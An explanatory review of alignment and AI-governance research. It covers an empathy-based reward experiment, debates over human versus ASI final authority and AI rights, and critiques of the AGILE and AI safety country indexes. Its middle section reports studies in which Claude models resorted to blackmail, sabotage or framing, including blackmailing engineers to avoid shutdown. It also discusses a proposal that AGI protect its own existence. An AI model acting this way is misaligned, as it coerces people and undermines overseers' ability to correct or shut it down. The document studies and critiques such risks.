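The second experiment takes its setting from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built six small grid worlds containing vats, some with a person trapped inside. Lu is the second of seven authors and one of three who contributed equally.

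The agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for each step. Nothing in this task reward tells it to rescue people or spare the vats. Instead, the team gave it 30 imaginary tasks with random rewards. As it explores, it learns how well it could do each task from each position. It can then compare the effect of an action with the effect of doing nothing:

total reward = (task reward − α × damage + β × empathy) / ((α + β)/2)

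"Damage" is the average loss across the imaginary tasks, with gains counted as zero. "Empathy" is the average change when the agent imagines itself in the other person's place. The weights α and β set how much each counts. The agent can itself fall into a vat and get stuck, so it learns that being trapped makes almost every task impossible.

Suppose there are only two imaginary tasks and both weights are 10. Smashing a vat changes the agent's prospects on the two tasks by −0.3 and +0.1. Only losses count as damage, so damage is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. Smashing the vat also improves the trapped person's prospects by 0.6 and 0.4, so empathy is the average, 0.5. With a penalty of 0.01 for taking one step, the total is (−0.01 − 1.5 + 5)/10, or about 0.35, and the agent smashes the vat. If the vat is empty, the total is about −0.15 and the agent leaves it alone.

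The results from three of the grid worlds show what each part does:

| Situation | Measure | Task reward only | Plus damage | Plus empathy | Plus both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty vat on the short route | Vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person trapped away from the route | People rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Rescue needs a detour to spare another vat | People rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

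An agent that only avoids damage never breaks a vat to save someone, while one with only empathy breaks empty vats for convenience. The team also tested Empathy DQN, an existing method in which an agent uses its own strategy to judge how others are doing. This agent rescued people near its route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

Tong and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that their method avoids side effects in all six worlds. In one world with no one trapped, only 67% of the vats survived with their method, compared with 50% for the agent with no damage penalty. The measure of empathy is also limited because it treats having more options as being better off, so an agent that used it might open a safety gate for a toddler.

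Both experiments show that designers can write a reward that makes a small agent help others at a cost to itself. They provide much less evidence about ASI. The second agent sees its entire world, a grid of 7 by 5 squares, and the people in the vats never move. Neither agent has supervisors it could deceive. This kind of motivation also doesn't clearly count as "intrinsic", because people wrote the empathy term and chose its weight, just as they choose the rewards in ordinary training. Tong and colleagues themselves say their method does not depend on the agent understanding human morality.

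### Who would have the final say?

Zhao and colleagues want humans to make the final decisions in external oversight, but they also want humans and ASI to design values jointly. Human decisions are final only if humans can overrule the outcome of that joint design, and in that case the ASI is only an adviser.

One way to reconcile these aims is to apply them at different times. In *Redefining Superalignment*, Zhao and colleagues reserve joint design for AI that has reached AGI, since less capable systems could not take part. Humans would decide alone until then and share the decision with AI afterwards. But they would then be giving up final authority just as AI was becoming hardest to supervise.

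Another is for humans to keep a veto on matters such as their own safety and negotiate about everything else. This fits the authors' demand for "inviolable red lines" and Lu's view in the *Patterns* interview that human control of robots comes first. It fits less well with the authors' suggestion that AI could redraw its own safety boundaries through reasoning. A veto is still the more sensible reading, but the authors do not explain how humans would enforce one against an ASI.

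It is also unclear why an ASI would keep to values it had helped design. Zhao and colleagues admit there would be "no guarantee" of harmony, but they think joint design would give an ASI "good reasons" to live peacefully with humans. Their third premise counts against this, because if an ASI would revise values that humans gave it because it could improve on them, it could revise the joint values for the same reason. People often keep agreements because they will need each other's cooperation later, but an ASI might not need humans.

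The best defence of the agreement is that an intrinsically aligned ASI would keep it without being bound to, because it would care about people. Safety would then depend on whether developers can create that care and check that it is real, and joint design would add little protection of its own. There may be other reasons for joint design, such as fairness to an ASI that has interests, or the chance to correct mistakes in human values.

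### Does training from outside change only the surface?

Zhao and colleagues argue that external supervision alone may produce "merely superficial alignment", because the system does not understand the reasons for its constraints. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, tested something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), using fictional scenarios where Claude could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

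They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well on the test and better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. In another experiment, documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

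So training from outside can affect behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples, especially when it teaches reasons. This supports the group's view that rules without understanding are fragile. But it also weakens their case for a brain-inspired self, since Kutasov and colleagues got these results by training an ordinary language model on text.

Training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found no such improvement on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Zhao and colleagues are therefore right to worry about superficial alignment, though they are mistaken if they think external training can produce nothing else.

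Good behaviour also doesn't reveal which values produced it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on documents they had learned from beforehand. Developers who trained an AI to be empathetic would likewise still have to find out whether it cared about people or had learned to act as if it did.

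### Should AI have rights?

Zhao and colleagues predict that AGI and ASI "will ask for" privacy, dignity and the right to exist. Pope Leo XIV, however, warned on 30 October 2026 against giving AI agents rights or legal personhood, according to AFPBB News (2026), whose Japanese headline quotes him as saying that machines are not human. He said that the people who develop AI agents must clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do.

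The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who heard the speech, quotes another part of it in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), where the Pope's first point is that the future of AI is not predetermined and that people must sometimes reject its uses. This also challenges the symbiosis principles, because if people can choose what AI becomes, they don't have to build systems that would demand rights.

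Judging from their published work, Lu and the co-authors would most likely reply that the Pope's warning is right about today's AI, which they also consider lifeless. Their principles give rights only to AGI and ASI, and hold creators responsible for checking what they build. Giving an AI rights need not remove its creators' responsibility, just as parents are responsible for children who have rights of their own. Lu and the co-authors would probably add that refusing to respect an ASI is dangerous, because they expect it to learn how to treat humans partly from how humans treat nature and AI.

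This reply deals with the worry about responsibility better than with the objection that machines are not persons. Parents stop being responsible when their children grow up, and the principles describe a future in which AI becomes autonomous. The reply also assumes that AGI would be alive. Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi, in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, doubt that biological ideas such as symbiosis apply to machines at all, partly because current AI has no drive to go on existing.

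Zeng, Lu and Sun would give AGI something like that drive, through the principle that it should protect its own existence. This is risky, even with their condition that it must not endanger humans. When Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened largely because Claude's safety training had gaps, so the model fell back on how AI behaves in stories. If they are correct, an AI could one day ask for a right to exist because it had read about machines that did, so the request alone would not show that it was alive.

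## How do Lu and co-authors measure countries' AI governance and safety?

After comparing what organisations said about AI in LAIP, Zeng and Lu began to compare what countries had done about it. In February 2024 their team released the AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, which scores countries out of 100. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition, which covered 14 countries and used 39 indicators. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the index to 40 countries and 43 indicators, in 17 dimensions and four pillars. There appears to be no 2026 edition, but Lu co-wrote a different comparison of countries that year.

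### The four pillars

The principle behind the index is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". A country where AI is advancing quickly needs more rules and institutions than one that barely uses it. The 2025 edition has these pillars:

| Pillar | Dimensions | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI development level | 3 | Publications, researchers, patents, large AI systems, data centres, supercomputers, investment |
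| AI governance environment | 2 | Recorded AI incidents (fewer is better) and the general quality of government, digital services and sustainable development |
| AI governance instruments | 7 | Strategies, governance bodies, principles, impact assessments, standards, laws, international agreements |
| AI governance effectiveness | 5 | Public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusion, open models and data, research on governance |

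The total score is the average of the four pillars, so it does not measure whether governance matches development. A country can raise its total by building data centres. Suppose one country scores 90 for development and 30 for instruments, while another scores 60 for both. If they are equal on the other two pillars, they get the same total, although only the second has rules that match its level of AI development.

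The team gets closer to its principle when it sorts countries into four types. "All-round leaders", such as China, the United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom, score well in all areas. "Governance overachievers", such as France and South Korea, are stronger on rules than on AI development, while "governance shortfallers", such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, are stronger on AI development than on rules. "Foundation seekers", such as India and South Africa, score lower in all areas. A government will learn more about what to fix from its type than from its rank.

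### From raw data to a country score

To put patents and supercomputers on the same scale, the team standardises the figures:

score = 25 × (x − μ)/σ + 50

Here x is the country's figure, μ is the average for all countries, and σ is how widely the countries' figures are spread. Zeng and colleagues call σ the variance, but the formula only makes sense with the standard deviation. An average country gets 50, and a country two standard deviations above average gets 100. The team limits scores to between 0 and 100.

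The indicator for AI publications averages a country's score for total papers with its score for papers per person. In an invented example, a country published 8,000 papers, when the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 6,000, so its score for the total is 25 × 0.5 + 50 = 62.5. It also published 40 papers per million people, when the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 40, so its score per person is 25 × (−0.5) + 50 = 37.5. Its indicator score is therefore 50. The team averages this with the three other indicators of research activity and rescales the result. It then averages the dimensions into pillars and the pillars into the overall score.

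Real figures are more uneven, because China and the United States together produce about 60% of the publications. This formula alone would give most other countries similar scores, a little below 50. The team therefore standardises repeatedly, removing some of the scores each time. Its description of this process is too brief for a reader to reproduce the results.

Laws are simpler to score. A country gets 100 if a comprehensive AI law is in force, 50 if it has published a draft or passed a law that has not yet taken effect, and 0 otherwise. Germany gets 100 because the EU's AI Act applies there. South Korea got 50 because its law, passed in December 2024, was not due to take effect until January 2026. Some indicators don't distinguish between countries. For example, all 40 have a national AI strategy, so they all get full marks for having one.

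When a figure is missing, the team projects it from the previous year's data or, if there is none, uses the country's average on related measures. These estimates matter most for public attitudes, because the main survey covered only 32 countries.

### China overtakes the United States

In the first edition, the United States ranked first with a score slightly above 70 and China second with 68.5, according to Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance*. In 2025, China ranked first and the United States second. Both scored above 60, as did Germany, while the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden scored between 50 and 60.

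China did well on development. It leads in patents, while the United States leads in supercomputing, data centres and private investment. China also did well on instruments and effectiveness, partly because of its openness. About half of the influential models the team counted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were Chinese, and a quarter were American. China was weaker on the governance environment, where its general readiness was towards the lower end of the 40 countries.

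Rich countries averaged 48 on development and 58 on instruments, compared with 24 and 38 for middle-income countries. But middle-income countries scored slightly higher on environment and effectiveness, because they had fewer recorded incidents and their people were more positive about AI.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a looser approach to AI legislation. As an example, they cite Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, whose repeal left the country still drafting a comprehensive law. Yet in their methodology section, they give the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 for such a law.

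Even if the American score on this indicator fell to 50, the effect would be small. The indicator is one of three in its dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, which is one of four. Without rescaling, the total would fall by 50/(3 × 7 × 4), or about 0.6 points, and the American lead had been more than 1.5 points. China was also still drafting its law, so it could not have scored above 50 on this indicator either.

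Other changes probably mattered more. The second edition has new indicators. Standardised scores also depend on which countries are in the sample, so adding 26 can change the order of the original 14 even if nothing in them has changed. Zeng and colleagues also credit China with "more consistent and stable" policies, but none of the indicators measures consistency.

The compilers work in Beijing, with funding from a national science programme and the city's science commission. This is a good reason to check their choices, but there is little sign that they set out to favour China. They ranked the United States first in 2024, and in a separate index in February 2025 they ranked the United States and the United Kingdom above China.

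### Weights and results

Equal averaging gives indicators very unequal weights, because some dimensions contain far fewer of them than others. Recorded AI incidents are the only indicator in one of the environment pillar's two dimensions, so they carry 1/8 of the total, or 12.5%. A comprehensive AI law carries 1/84, or about 1.2%. It is hard to see why incidents should count ten times as much as the law, especially since a country with many AI companies and journalists will have more incidents on record than one where failures go unreported.

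The effectiveness pillar includes indicators such as trust in AI, school mathematics scores and internet use by older people, but it does not measure whether governance works. Trust raises a country's score whether people trust AI because it is safe or because they have not heard about its failures. The count of governance research includes a paper if its title contains a word such as "privacy" or "transparency", so it has much the same weakness as LAIP's keyword counts.

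It is also easier to count good laws than to measure good enforcement. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), an article largely favourable to AGILE, warns that some countries have strong strategies but weak enforcement. It attributes the high scores of Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea partly to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. None of the 43 indicators covers sandboxes, so that explanation doesn't come from the scores. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) objects more broadly to indexes of this kind, arguing that a government can win a seat on a standards body without the body's standards ever protecting people in their homes.

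Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in scarce data can significantly affect scores, so they combine several sources. They infer researchers' gender from names, and acknowledge that this can be wrong for names that both men and women use. Because legal systems differ, they accept decrees and court precedents as well as statutes. These caveats concern the inputs, but the larger problem is that it is unclear what the total score means.

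### The Global Index for AI Safety

In February 2025, Zeng, Lu and colleagues applied the AGILE framework to safety in *Global Index for AI Safety*. The index scored 40 countries on six pillars: governance environment, national institutions, governance instruments, research, international participation, and preparation for AI risks that threaten humanity's survival ("existential safety preemption"). Lu is the second of 11 authors.

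The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Twelve countries scored above 40 points, and the other 28 countries scored below 28 points. The team published the scores in order but says it does not want to label countries as "paragons or laggards".

Argentina, in 13th place, shows how much a country's rank depends on what the team counts. It took part in none of the ten international initiatives that the team checked, and the team listed no safety law or technical framework for it. The team did credit it with a national AI safety institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, but the government page it cites is about new tools against cybercrime, so the unit may have little to do with making AI safe. The laws that the team lists for other countries are also only loosely related to AI safety. Most are about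 cybersecurity and information security, as the team acknowledges, and China's entry is its Cybersecurity Law of 2016.

The existential safety pillar has two parts. Government planning counts for 60%, and the team recorded none in any country. Industry counts for 40%, using grades for companies' existential safety strategies from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Only six companies had grades:

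| Country | Company | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Anthropic | D+ |
| United States | OpenAI | D− |
| United States | xAI | F |
| United States | Meta | F |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | D |
| China | Zhipu AI | F |

From this, Zeng and colleagues conclude that planning for existential risk is lacking in all countries. The conclusion is plausible, and the company grades support it, but they cover only three countries. For the other 37, it depends entirely on the team's judgement that no government has a strategy, and the team doesn't explain what would qualify as one. The pillar also barely distinguishes between countries, because no government earns points and even a country whose companies all had perfect grades could score no more than 40 out of 100.

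### Newer comparisons in 2026

Lu is also in the writing group for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report assesses how ready 24 countries are for risks from the most capable AI, and its writers say the results should not be used as a ranking.

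The new framework drops patents, supercomputers and investment, so a country gets no credit just for having more AI. It also measures action more often. Its 130 detailed indicators include whether regulators have suspended or restricted a system, whether agencies have practised for an AI emergency, and whether anyone has reviewed past incidents. Countries do less well on these stricter indicators. Sixteen of the 24 have relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six have them for reporting incidents and five for controlling risks when systems are deployed.

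The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is based on human rights. Researchers with knowledge of particular countries assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions for the index. The average score was about 35 out of 100, and there was evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy framework was active.

| | AGILE Index 2025 | World Internet Conference 2026 | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 |
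| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | 40 countries | 24 countries | 135 countries and jurisdictions |
| Main concern | Governance relative to AI development | Readiness for risks from frontier AI | Human rights and the public interest |
| Evidence about policies | Mostly whether they exist | Existence and some records of use | Existence, legal force and implementation |
| Ranking | Yes | No | Yes |

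Adams and colleagues also deduct points when there is credible evidence that a government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. AGILE has no such penalty, so a government's abusive use of AI lowers its country's score only indirectly, for example if it appears in an incident database. The rights-based index is therefore better for judging whether governments themselves use AI responsibly, while AGILE covers more of the conditions around governance, including research, industry and public opinion.

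Neither index can show that governance works. The methodology for the rights-based index, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index does not directly assess effectiveness or real-world impact, although it underwent an independent statistical check. Its funders include the Canadian and British governments, so, like AGILE, it takes money from governments that it scores.

### What the indexes would capture of China's position

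Chinese government documents have started to address the risk of losing control over AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Lu also helped write, credits China with guidelines for trustworthy AI that address this risk. In July 2026, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis management.

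The same policy strongly favours development. China's stated principle is to balance development and safety, and its May 2026 document on AI agents both promotes their "innovative development" and sets standards for their use. In the 2025 report, the World Internet Conference also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for obstructing cooperation on safety. This is the conference's position, not an official Chinese statement, but it shows why a shared worry about losing control may not lead to agreement on who should restrain whom.

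AGILE scores would not reflect most of this. China's April 2026 rules on human-like AI would not raise its score for sector-specific laws, because its earlier rules on generative AI already qualify for full marks. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The organization would count only if the team added it to the list of international mechanisms, and adding it would reward the countries that had joined China's initiative.

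The Global Index for AI Safety could give China credit for its guidelines on loss of control, but the team would have to decide whether a statement of principle amounts to a plan. The 2026 framework is better suited to the question because it covers rules for agents, emergency exercises and actual restrictions on AI systems. It could record that a regulator had stopped a dangerous system, but not show whether the regulator would do so if that meant falling behind the United States.
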